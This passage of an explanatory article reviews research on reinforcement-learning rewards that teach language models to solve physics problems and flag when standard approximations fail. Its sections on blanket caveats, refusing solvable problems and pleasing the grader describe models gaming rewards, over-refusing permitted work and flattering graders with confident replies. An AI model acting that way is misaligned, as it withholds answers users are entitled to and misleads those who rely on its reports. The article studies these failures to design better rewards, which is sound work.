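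$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

| Success rate per attempt, p | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |

About one group in 125 is mixed when p = 0.001, and none are when p = 0, however long training lasts.

### What improved

In a first study, Ran and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 190 ordinary textbook problems and variants with different numbers. Its accuracy rose by 24 points on new problems of the same kind and by 19 points on 131 problems from hydrology, soil science, environmental chemistry and ecology. Training with a coin flip as the reward barely changed accuracy, so the gains depended on rewarding right answers.

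The second study used 70 of the mechanisms. The researchers split them in half, keeping related mechanisms together, then trained each model on one half and tested it on the other. They also tested the trained models on 46 traps made from textbook problems. On these traps, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 2.2% to 16.8% (interval 9.2 to 25.0), and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 34.8% to 54.9% (43.5 to 66.3).

The second result puts Qwen3.5-9B level with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is about 30 times its size and scored 56.5%. Both models had thinking off, and only Qwen3.5-9B had trained on the mechanisms. With thinking on, DeepSeek V4 Flash solves nearly all of these traps.

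A model can score higher on traps without getting better at noticing changed conditions. On a separate set of problems, the trained Qwen3-8B gained 20 points on traps that cross a limit, 21 on traps that change only a geometrical detail, and 40 on the originals. It had improved at atmospheric science in general, and by at least as much on problems where the usual method still worked as on those where it didn't.

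The gains also carried over unevenly to mechanisms outside the training half. Learning how carbon dioxide's forcing depends on its concentration doesn't help a model work out how fast a raindrop evaporates. On the mechanisms outside the training half, Qwen3-8B's out-of-regime accuracy rose by only 2 to 9 points, depending on the training version. Qwen3.5-9B's rose by at least 15 points in three of the five versions.

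### Formulas the model never produces

Before training, Ran and colleagues tested each model on 20 out-of-regime problems per mechanism. They drew 64 answers to each problem, or 1,280 per model for each mechanism. A model's pass@64 is the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts. They counted a mechanism as learned if accuracy on its out-of-regime problems reached 50% after training.

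For 14 mechanisms, Qwen3-8B never produced a right answer, and 13 of these stayed unlearned. Qwen3.5-9B had five such mechanisms and learned two. Altogether the models learned 3 of 19. For those they had solved more often, the prospects were much better:

| Success rate per attempt before training | Learned by Qwen3-8B | Learned by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 6 of 32 | 4 of 9 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 10 of 14 | 2 of 3 |
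| 2% to 10% | 7 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| 10% or more | 10 of 10 | 16 of 16 |

Pass@64 was a good predictor of which mechanisms a model would learn. In about 91% of pairs of one learned and one unlearned mechanism, the learned one had the higher pass@64.

A model with a pass@64 of zero may still be able to solve the problem. After 1,280 failures, its true success rate could be as high as about 0.2%, and training draws many more attempts. Qwen3.5-9B never found the logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide before training, but it learned that formula in training, along with one other mechanism it had never solved. Some early successes were flukes, since only about half of the rare correct programs still gave the right answer when the researchers reran them with new numbers.

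More training did not help with the hardest cases. The researchers picked eight mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had failed to learn and trained one of the finished models on them for another 200 steps, with roughly ten times as many attempts at each problem. The model learned none of them. For seven of the eight, none of the roughly 8,500 attempts per mechanism earned a reward, which puts the success rate below about 0.04%.

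### Adding a few worked examples

If a model never finds the right formula by itself, a developer can put the formula into the training data. Ran and colleagues did this for 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had rarely or never solved and had failed to learn from the answer reward. They gave the model the formula, had it write a program, and checked that the program worked on both sides of the limit. They then removed the formula from the question and kept the program as a worked example. Because the model wrote the examples itself, no stronger model was needed.

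The model saw zero, one, two or four examples of each mechanism in a short round of supervised fine-tuning, with the number chosen at random for each. Without random assignment, the mechanisms with examples might have been easier ones. The answer-reward training that followed was the same for all mechanisms.

The researchers did this in two runs, for a total of 34 cases. The model learned 16 of the 26 cases that had examples and none of the eight that didn't. Average out-of-regime accuracy was 61 points higher with examples (interval 38.5 to 82.9).

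Most of the gain came after the examples, during reinforcement learning:

| Worked examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 87.5% |

The formula for mixed groups suggests why. Even at a success rate of 3.3%, about 24% of groups are mixed, so reinforcement learning has some correct answers to reinforce.

A replication on Ministral 3 8B missed the criterion set in advance, which required a difference of at least 30 points and an interval above zero. The difference was 50 points, but the interval ran from −20 to 94. The comparison group had only three mechanisms, and the model learned one of them without any examples of it, because general fine-tuning on its own correct solutions had already raised its success rate slightly above zero. The difference was in the same direction as in the first experiment, but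 the replication adds little certainty.

Stating the formula in a sentence in the training data changed accuracy by 6.5 points (−9.0 to 20.0), much less than showing it in a program did. After fine-tuning, the models never reproduced the sentence when asked for it and rarely used the formula in their solutions. But putting one such sentence in a prompt restores most of the lost accuracy. A developer who adds a list of formulas to the training data shouldn't expect the model to use them.

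### Guidance from a copy that sees the formula

The second remedy uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The student, Qwen3-8B, writes a program to solve a problem without seeing the formula. The teacher has the formula in its prompt and assigns probabilities to each possible next token of the student's program. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, in addition to using the usual reward for correct answers. For carbon dioxide, the teacher would presumably give a logarithm a higher probability at the point where the student is about to multiply. The student therefore gets guidance on every token, even when all its answers are wrong.

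Ran and colleagues tested this on seven mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved unaided but usually solved when given the formula. When the teacher saw the correct formula, the student's accuracy rose from 0% to 71% (interval 40 to 95), and it learned five of the seven mechanisms. When the teacher saw no formula, or the formula for a different mechanism, accuracy stayed at 0%. The improvement here therefore depended on the teacher seeing the correct formula, although each control was run only once.

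In two studies using mathematics problems, the content of the guidance mattered much less. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, trained models to move away from a teacher that saw a worked solution. Qwen3-8B's score on a competition test rose from about 26% to 73%. When the teacher instead saw the solution to an unrelated problem, the score still reached 71.5%. The models' answers grew several times longer, which probably explains the gains. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.1 points from a teacher with a polished solution and 1.8 from one with no solution.

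These results may be compatible. A model that knows enough mathematics to solve a problem may only need to reason for longer, but longer reasoning won't supply a formula that the model never produces. In the atmospheric problems, a bigger teacher would not have replaced the formula either. Qwen3-32B, without the formula, solved none of the 14 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved.

The student's pass@64 predicted what it would learn from the answer reward, and the teacher's accuracy with the formula predicted what the student would learn from guidance, so a developer can use these two measurements to choose a method. The two sets of runs are not directly comparable, though, because the guided runs did not replace groups whose rewards were all identical.

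It is unclear how well either remedy works on problems unlike those in training. The test problems used the training templates with new numbers. On the 46 textbook traps, models trained with worked examples scored 19.0%, compared with 15.2% for models that had the same training without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Models trained with a teacher stayed below 10%.

One case suggests that models can learn a formula well and still fail to apply it to a new problem. Liquid water makes a cloud heavier and reduces its buoyancy. Every model trained on the template for this effect solved all of the template's out-of-regime problems. Only 1 of 22 trained models solved a textbook thunderstorm problem that needs the same correction.

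### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it can already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, whereas learning from a stronger model can add new ones.

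*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) found the evidence for such overtaking weaker than it looked. Of nine publicly available trained models, only one showed it with statistical support, and only narrowly, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for testing several models. A limit on answer length can also create or hide the effect, because it cuts off the original model's longer answers more often. Noise is also a concern in *What Broke & Why* (2026), which reports a fall in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3% for Qwen3-14B, a difference of a single problem if the test had 30.

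Yang tested models on 1,060 new problems with a generous length limit and did find real overtaking for two small models, but none for two larger ones. Training made the hard problems easier on average. The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems the original model could solve. On these, the trained model settled on one wrong answer. For example, one original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

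A few worked solutions also seem to help models solve mathematics problems that they previously could not. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on 20 worked solutions to problems that a model rarely or never solved. Across five models, 226 of the 538 problems that had gone unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable. The totals also imply that about 38 previously solvable problems went unsolved after training. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the average share of problems solved in 256 attempts, although it helped some models a good deal.

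The atmospheric results fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning mostly made rare successes reliable, and worked examples produced rare successes where there had been none. Qwen3-8B may already have had some of the knowledge before training, since it could use several of the formulas it never produced when given them.

### Accuracy rose while discrimination fell

One might expect a model that has learned to give right answers on both sides of a limit to know where the limit is. Ran and colleagues tested this by asking the models, before and after training, whether the standard formula held. They looked only at the mechanisms that each model had learned from being rewarded for right answers.

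On those mechanisms, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 37% to about 95% on in-regime problems and from 8% to at least 50% on out-of-regime problems. But its discrimination, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, fell by 9.5 points (interval −19.5 to −0.3). For Qwen3.5-9B it fell by 15.2 points (−27.3 to −4.2). Models trained with worked examples or a teacher showed no clear change.

The researchers planned this analysis after seeing their main results, and the interval for Qwen3-8B almost reaches zero. The evidence for Qwen3.5-9B is stronger. Even on a cautious reading, the results show large gains in accuracy with no improvement in judgement.

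The remaining errors also changed. On mechanisms not used in training, the share of wrong answers that matched the standard formula rose from 31% to about 51%. It did not rise when the reward was random. Training presumably removed many bugs and garbled formulas, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from using a familiar formula where it doesn't apply. On mechanisms used in training, the typical wrong answer was off by 46%, down from 89%. A user would probably find the remaining errors more believable, but these figures don't show that any particular error became harder to spot, because the mix of mechanisms producing errors changed.

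### Why discrimination might fall

The simplest explanation is that the model learned one general formula and used it everywhere. For a rise in carbon dioxide from 280 to 290 ppm, the logarithmic formula gives 0.188 W/m² and the linear one gives 0.191, and both count as right. For a rise to 560 ppm, only the logarithmic formula is right. A model that always uses it gets the full reward without checking the size of the rise. The same strategy works for every mechanism, because the general and approximate formulas agree within 2% on every problem where the approximation holds.

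This explanation fits the accuracy results. In 166 cases where a model learned to solve a mechanism's out-of-regime problems, its in-regime accuracy never fell by more than 10 points. But a model that chose correctly between two formulas could have the same accuracy, and Ran and colleagues leave the question open. The in-regime answers could help settle it, because an answer of 0.188 suggests the model used the logarithmic formula, while 0.191 suggests it used the linear one.

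Using a general formula explains why the model's judgement need not improve, but not why it should get worse. Training may also change how the model interprets the question. If it now uses the logarithmic formula every time, it may take "the standard treatment" to mean that formula and correctly call it valid at 560 ppm, which the test would count as a miss. The question's wording would then account for part of the fall in discrimination, and naming the linear formula in the question would avoid this.

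The answer reward may also make models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with thinking off. The model's average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even though its accuracy improved. An overconfident model may also accept its own formula too readily.

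Higher confidence alone might not reduce discrimination, because it could lower hits and false alarms equally. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) offers a closer parallel, measuring how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On one question-answering test, rewarding only correctness raised a small model's accuracy from 45% to 63%, while its separation score fell from 0.59 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. This makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it, because confidence in an answer differs from a judgment about whether a formula holds.

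The models were never asked for a verdict in the answer-reward runs, so the reward could not have acted on verdicts directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simple simulation that an unrewarded trait rises or falls according to its correlation with the reward, but only if some training outputs display the trait. The fall in discrimination is therefore more likely a side effect of other changes in the model. These models can learn to judge a formula, since discrimination was higher in runs that also rewarded a correct verdict.

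All the models trained here had 8 to 9 billion parameters and were trained with thinking off, so larger models may behave differently. A better test of whether training for accuracy can also teach judgement would use problems in which no single formula works on both sides of the limit. The overloaded beams are one example, because there is no valid residual moment to calculate past the collapse load. A model can't earn the reward on beams both below and above that load unless it tells them apart.

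## Rewarding a correct warning

A model rewarded only for right answers can earn the full reward without ever judging whether a formula applies. A developer who wants warnings therefore has to reward them directly, but the simplest ways of doing that can teach the model to warn always or never.

### Why grading right answers favours guessing

A model gets no answer reward for warning that 90° is too large for the standard pendulum formula if it can't produce a replacement. Guessing earns more reward on average, because any answer between about 2.25 and 2.49 seconds is within 5% of the true period and a wrong guess isn't penalised.

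Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this holds for right-or-wrong grading in general. A guess that is right with probability p scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then scores

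$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. Yang and Wang's prompt for beams and disks used the 9-point version, with mixed results.

Unlike "I don't know", a warning that an approximation no longer holds can accompany an answer. The reward for the answer doesn't depend on the warning, so the warning needs a separate reward.

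### The arithmetic of a reward for verdicts

The simplest such reward is one point for each correct validity judgement. If a share s of the problems is out-of-regime, the average score is

$$sH+(1-s)(1-F)$$

With equal numbers of both kinds, s is 0.5 and the score becomes (1 + H − F)/2. It then depends only on discrimination, and a model that always flags gets 0.5, the same as one that never does. With other mixes, one of those two strategies does better than the other. The last column below uses the rates Ran and colleagues measured for DeepSeek V4 Flash:

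| Share out-of-regime | Never flags | Always flags | H = 32%, F = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

When 5% of problems are out-of-regime, a model that never warns scores higher than one whose warnings are informative. The two score the same when about 16% of problems are out-of-regime. A developer who trains on a realistic mix of problems, most of them in-regime, may therefore teach the model not to warn.

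The score also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost A. If the model thinks the standard formula fails with probability p, staying silent costs pM on average and flagging costs (1 − p)A. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{A}{A+M}$$

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, a flag pays as soon as the chance of failure exceeds 10%.

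At s = 0.05, only 22% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's flags would be right. Acting on them would still be worthwhile if a miss were more than about 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were more than about 26 times as bad, the user would do better to treat every answer as flagged, because too many unflagged answers would be wrong.

Training on equal numbers of in-regime and out-of-regime problems avoids rewarding silence, but it implicitly assumes how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. On such a set, the best strategy is to flag a problem whenever the evidence points even slightly towards failure. In work where only one problem in 20 is out-of-regime, that strategy makes sense only if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is actually 5 times as harmful, the training set should have 19/5, or 3.8, in-regime problems for each out-of-regime one.

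Changing the mix is safer than changing the number of points per verdict. If the attempts in a DAPO group differ only in their verdicts, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels any weight the developer has given the verdicts.

### The judgement reward

Ran and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with a reward of this kind. The prompt asked the model to provide a program and report whether the standard treatment was valid. The model earned 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correctly judging whether the treatment was valid.

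Discrimination on mechanisms the models had not trained on was 25.3 points higher (interval 15.8 to 35.6) than with the answer reward for Qwen3-8B, and 54.9 points higher (44.3 to 65.4) for Qwen3.5-9B. This is the most direct published evidence that training can improve a model's judgement of formulas, including formulas it did not train on.

Some of the 25- or 55-point difference may have other causes. The comparison models were trained on the answer reward, which had lowered discrimination on the mechanisms they learned. If it also lowered discrimination on the new mechanisms, part of the difference reflects that drop rather than an improvement from the judgement reward. Although the mechanisms in the test were new, the models trained with the judgement reward had also practised answering the validity question, which the others had never seen in training.

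The result also missed one of the conditions that Ran and colleagues had set in advance. For Qwen3-8B, they required a gain in discrimination of at least 20 points with an interval above zero, readable verdicts in at least 80% of replies, and accuracy within 3 points of the answer-reward model. For Qwen3.5-9B, which could already detect the limits to some extent, the first requirement was a gain of 15 points over the untrained model. The accuracy condition guards against a model that judges formulas better but calculates worse. Neither model met that condition at first, so Ran and colleagues report the size of the gains but don't claim to have met all the conditions.

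Their table of outcomes shows only that the accuracies differed by more than 3 points, not which was higher, so the judgement reward may have raised or lowered accuracy. When they included a second training run of Qwen3.5-9B, the difference fell within 3 points, which suggests that it was partly noise. A developer who copies this reward should measure accuracy too.

The small weight on the verdict matters less than it seems. If all eight answers in a group are right but only four of the verdicts are, four attempts earn a reward of 1.0 and four earn 0.8. After DAPO's division, their advantages are +0.94 and −0.94, the same as if the verdict had been worth a full point. The same happens when all eight answers are wrong and half the verdicts are right. The answer reward provides no training signal in either case, but the judgement reward still can, so a model could in principle learn to flag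 a problem like the methane one before it can solve it.

However, this reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is consistent with the verdict. A model that labels the standard formula invalid and then uses it anyway still receives 0.2.

### Running the same program on both problems

Ran and colleagues also tried a counterfactual reward, which gives 0 to a program with a wrong answer and 0.5 to one with a right answer. The checker then changes the critical quantity to its value in the matching in-regime problem and runs the same program again. If that answer is also right, the reward is 1.

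On the mechanisms used in training, accuracy was 3.1 points higher than with the answer reward (−0.5 to 7.7), a difference that could be due to chance. The effect is small partly because a program that uses the general formula everywhere passes both runs, so a model can earn the reward without identifying where the limit is. The reward mostly filters out answers that are right by coincidence and formulas that work only far beyond the limit.

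In an untested variant, the program would return its number along with a verdict on whether the approximation is valid. For the pendulum, it might compute the amplitude in radians, compare it with the largest angle allowed at the stated tolerance, and return "invalid" at 90°. When the checker reruns it at 5°, the verdict should change to "valid". A program that always or never flags the approximation would fail one of the two runs and earn no reward.

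### Scoring assumptions and testing the reasoning

Yang and colleagues reward a model for how it sets up a problem, to discourage the unstated changes they call modeling drift. In its reply, the model first lists the objects, laws and assumptions, then works through the solution in simplified code.

To score the first part, a language model (GPT-4o mini) breaks it down into three kinds of item and does the same with a reference version based on the correct solution:

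- a quantity, the law that governs it, and where in the problem that law applies;
- two laws and the variable that connects them;
- an assumption and the law that depends on it.

For each kind, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{matching items}}{\text{items in the reply}+\text{items in the reference}}$$

and the modelling reward R_M is the average of the three. The third kind is the relevant one here. If a model assumes a small angle at 90° and the reference doesn't, the extra item lowers its score.

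To score the second part, a small model translates the simplified code into Python, and a checker runs an average of about seven tests on it. These draw on a library of 147 physical laws. Some test whether quantities such as energy balance, some whether the steps agree with one another, and some whether the answer responds correctly when an input changes. The solving reward R_S is the share of tests passed. The total is

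$$R=0.4R_M+0.4R_S+0.2R_A$$

where R_A is the reward for right final answers.

Testing how an answer responds to a changed input looks promising for approximations. If the amplitude of a pendulum rises from 90° to 99°, the true period grows by about 4%, but the standard formula gives the same answer. A test that changed the amplitude would therefore reveal use of the formula without access to the model's reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' example, a test increases the radius of the ball's track by 10% and checks that the final speed rises with the square root of the radius.

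The method raised accuracy considerably. The table gives the share of sub-questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly on two physics benchmarks:

| Training | PhysReason | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 18.5% |
| Answer reward only | 32.8% | 19.2% |
| Best alternative, a language model as judge | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| Modelling and answer rewards | 44.0% | 25.1% |
| Solving and answer rewards | 45.3% | 25.7% |
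| All three | 47.9% | 29.0% |

The test sets are small (120 and 99 problems), but the PhysReason result held up in three separate training runs (47.3% to 49.1%). The biggest lead over the best alternative was 12.2 points, for the 4-billion-parameter version of the model. After training on physics, the larger model also scored 56.7% on a 30-problem mathematics competition, compared with 46.7% with the answer reward, a difference of only three problems.

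Some of the gain comes from a step before reinforcement learning, in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on solutions rewritten in the two-part format. Without that step, a model trained with their rewards scored 37.3% on PhysReason, compared with 31.4% for one trained with rewards from a judge that saw the reference solution. A developer should therefore expect to need both the rewritten examples and the rewards.

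Like the judgement reward, the solving reward helps when all the answers in a group are wrong. With the answer reward alone, 30% of groups gave the model nothing to learn from, and the checker reduced that to 9%. The checker gave no credit to 4.9% of the correct solutions that ran, and it had a false-positive rate of 15.8%, mostly because it doesn't detect errors made after the last step it tests.

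Yang and colleagues measured only whether final answers were right. They didn't count warnings or compare a model's verdicts on either side of an approximation's limit, and they ran no experiment that removed the assumption score while keeping the other two modelling scores. Their results show that scoring the set-up and testing the reasoning improves answers, but it is unknown whether this also teaches a model to warn.

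### Rewarding honest confidence

A third approach is to reward the model for stating how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.09 if it admits this and −0.40 if it claims certainty. Because p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

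Both terms are necessary. With only the second, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and get a perfect score.

Training Qwen2.5-7B this way hardly changed its accuracy but made its confidence far more honest. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate:

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other subjects |
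|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Factual questions | Answer and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Answer only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Answer and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The improvement carried over to other subjects, although an average gap of 21 to 25 points is still large. Asking for an analysis of uncertainty helped much less than training. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only on correct factual answers this way, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

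A model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for a warning that the approximation fails. If a model gets 60% of pendulum questions right and states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its confidence that the small-angle approximation holds for a 5° swing and fails for a 90° one. Low confidence also doesn't show whether the model doubts the formula or its own arithmetic.

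The same scoring could apply to the verdict instead. The model would state the probability q that the standard formula fails, and the reward would subtract (q − z)², where z is 1 for an out-of-regime problem and 0 for an in-regime one. Nobody seems to have tried this for approximations. Each user could then choose a warning threshold based on how much harm a missed failure or a false warning would do. Users could also correct the stated probability if out-of-regime problems were more common in training than in practice. For example, if a model trained on equal numbers of both kinds states 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. If only one problem in 20 is out-of-regime in practice, the corrected odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

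### Blanket caveats

In-regime problems, where the approximation holds, are the first safeguard against rewarding a model that writes "this formula may not apply" under every answer. But if the test has equal numbers of in-regime and out-of-regime problems, that model still earns half the credit for verdicts.

A stronger defence is to give credit only if the flag includes the control parameter, its value and the limit. At a tolerance of 1%, a good flag for the pendulum would give the amplitude as 1.57 radians and the formula's limit as about 0.40 radians. A stock phrase can't include the right value for each problem, and ordinary code can check both numbers.

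The model might instead list every assumption it can think of, but Yang and colleagues' formula lowers the score for extra assumptions. If the reference has three assumptions and the reply lists ten, including those three, the score is 2 × 3/(10 + 3), or 0.46, compared with 1 for listing only the right three.

### Refusing solvable problems

If a warning earns points and an attempt may fail, a model can learn to warn without attempting the problem. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, some of which were unsolvable, for example because a key fact was missing. The models earned a reward of 1 for answering a solvable problem correctly or for saying "I don't know" to an unsolvable one.

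Without unsolvable problems in the training set, models almost stopped refusing. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1% of the unsolvable problems in the main test. When 10% of the training problems were unsolvable, it refused 73%, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 88% on school-level word problems and from 55% to 47% on a set of 40 competition problems. When half were unsolvable, its average accuracy across five tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

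The reward itself explains part of that loss. A model that refuses every problem earns an average reward of s, the share of unsolvable problems, while one that answers every problem earns (1 − s)a, where a is its accuracy on solvable problems. For a = 0.55, refusing everything earns more once s exceeds 35%. Faulty labels may also have contributed. A manual check found that about 13% of the problems a language model had tried to make unsolvable were unsuitable, often because they still had an answer. Training on those rewards the model for refusing solvable problems.

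Most of this is avoidable for approximations. A pendulum that swings too widely for the small-angle formula still has a period, so the reward should score the warning and the number separately and never accept a warning in place of a number that exists. Refusal should earn full credit only where no valid answer exists, as with the residual moment of a collapsed beam. Wrong labels are also less likely, because a test builder can calculate where the approximation stops holding.

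### Flags that depend on the format

Shi and colleagues told the model in every question to put "I don't know" in a box if it didn't know the answer, and they counted only that exact phrase in the box as a refusal. When 10% of the training problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% when none were, so the habit carried over from mathematics to facts. But the test used the same instruction and box as the training, so it doesn't show what the model would do when a user asks an ordinary question.

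The judgement reward raises the same doubt, because Ran and colleagues always asked the model for a verdict. Yang and Wang found that changing one status label more than doubled Opus 5's rejections, so format can matter a great deal. The remedy is to vary the wording in training, leave out any request for a verdict in many of the problems, and reserve at least one format for the final test. Nobody has yet shown that this produces unprompted warnings about approximations.

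### Pleasing the grader

When the grader is a language model or a person, training can teach a model to say what sounds good instead of what is right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings pick up the same preference. That preference would discourage correct warnings. A developer who tells the grader to favour warnings may instead get impressive-sounding warnings about limits that don't matter.

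Numbers are harder to fake because a program can compare the stated amplitude with the one in the question and the stated limit with the answer key. If a language model has to read free text, it should only extract the numbers, and code should do the scoring. Yang and colleagues found some support for this. When they replaced their grader, GPT-4o mini, with a much weaker model, accuracy on PhysReason fell by about 2 points if the grader only extracted items and by 3 to 4 points if it judged the quality of the set-up. Extraction can still go wrong, so someone should read a sample of the highest-scoring replies.

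### A recipe

The following procedure combines these parts. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Write matched pairs of problems, well away from the limit on both sides. Start with equal numbers, which is how Ran and colleagues trained, and add in-regime problems if a miss costs less than the mix implies. Include some problems that have no valid answer beyond the limit. Using these in training is untested.

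2. Fine-tune briefly on a few worked examples for formulas the model rarely produces. This is tested for answers. Examples that also compare the control parameter with the limit are a proposal. Keep this stage short and check other subjects afterwards, because a similar warm-up by Damani and colleagues improved calibration but cut accuracy on unrelated subjects from 51% to 44%.

3. Ask for a program that returns the answer, the control parameter, the limit and a verdict. Run it on both problems of the pair and count the verdict only if it is right both times. The two runs come from the counterfactual reward, but using them to check verdicts is untested.

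4. Give 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for a right verdict, the weights Ran and colleagues used. As a proposal, withhold the 0.2 unless the control parameter and the limit are also right. If this makes the 0.2 too rare to learn from, begin by rewarding the bare verdict.

5. Once the model solves most kinds of problem at least occasionally, deduct 0.2 for a wrong number. Guessing then pays only when the chance of being right exceeds 20%. This is also untested, and a deduction from the start could teach the model to stop trying.

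6. In part of the training, ask ordinary questions with no mention of validity, and reward warnings that appear in the prose. This is the least certain step.

7. Test on new mechanisms and in a format that the model hasn't seen, without asking for a verdict. Report accuracy, H and F separately, decide beforehand how much accuracy may fall, and recalculate the results for the share of out-of-regime problems expected in use.

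With steps 4 and 5 in place, replies to the one-metre pendulum question at a tolerance of 1% would score as follows:

| Starting angle | Reply | Answer reward | Proposed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2.37 seconds, with a flag giving the amplitude and the limit | 1 | 1.0 |
| 90° | 2.37 seconds, no flag | 1 | 0.8 |
| 90° | No number, but the same flag | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90° | 2.01 seconds, with the same flag | 0 | 0 |
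| 90° | 2.01 seconds, "assuming small oscillations" | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5° | 2.01 seconds, noting that 0.087 radians is within the limit | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5° | 2.01 seconds, "this formula may not apply" | 1 | 0.8 |
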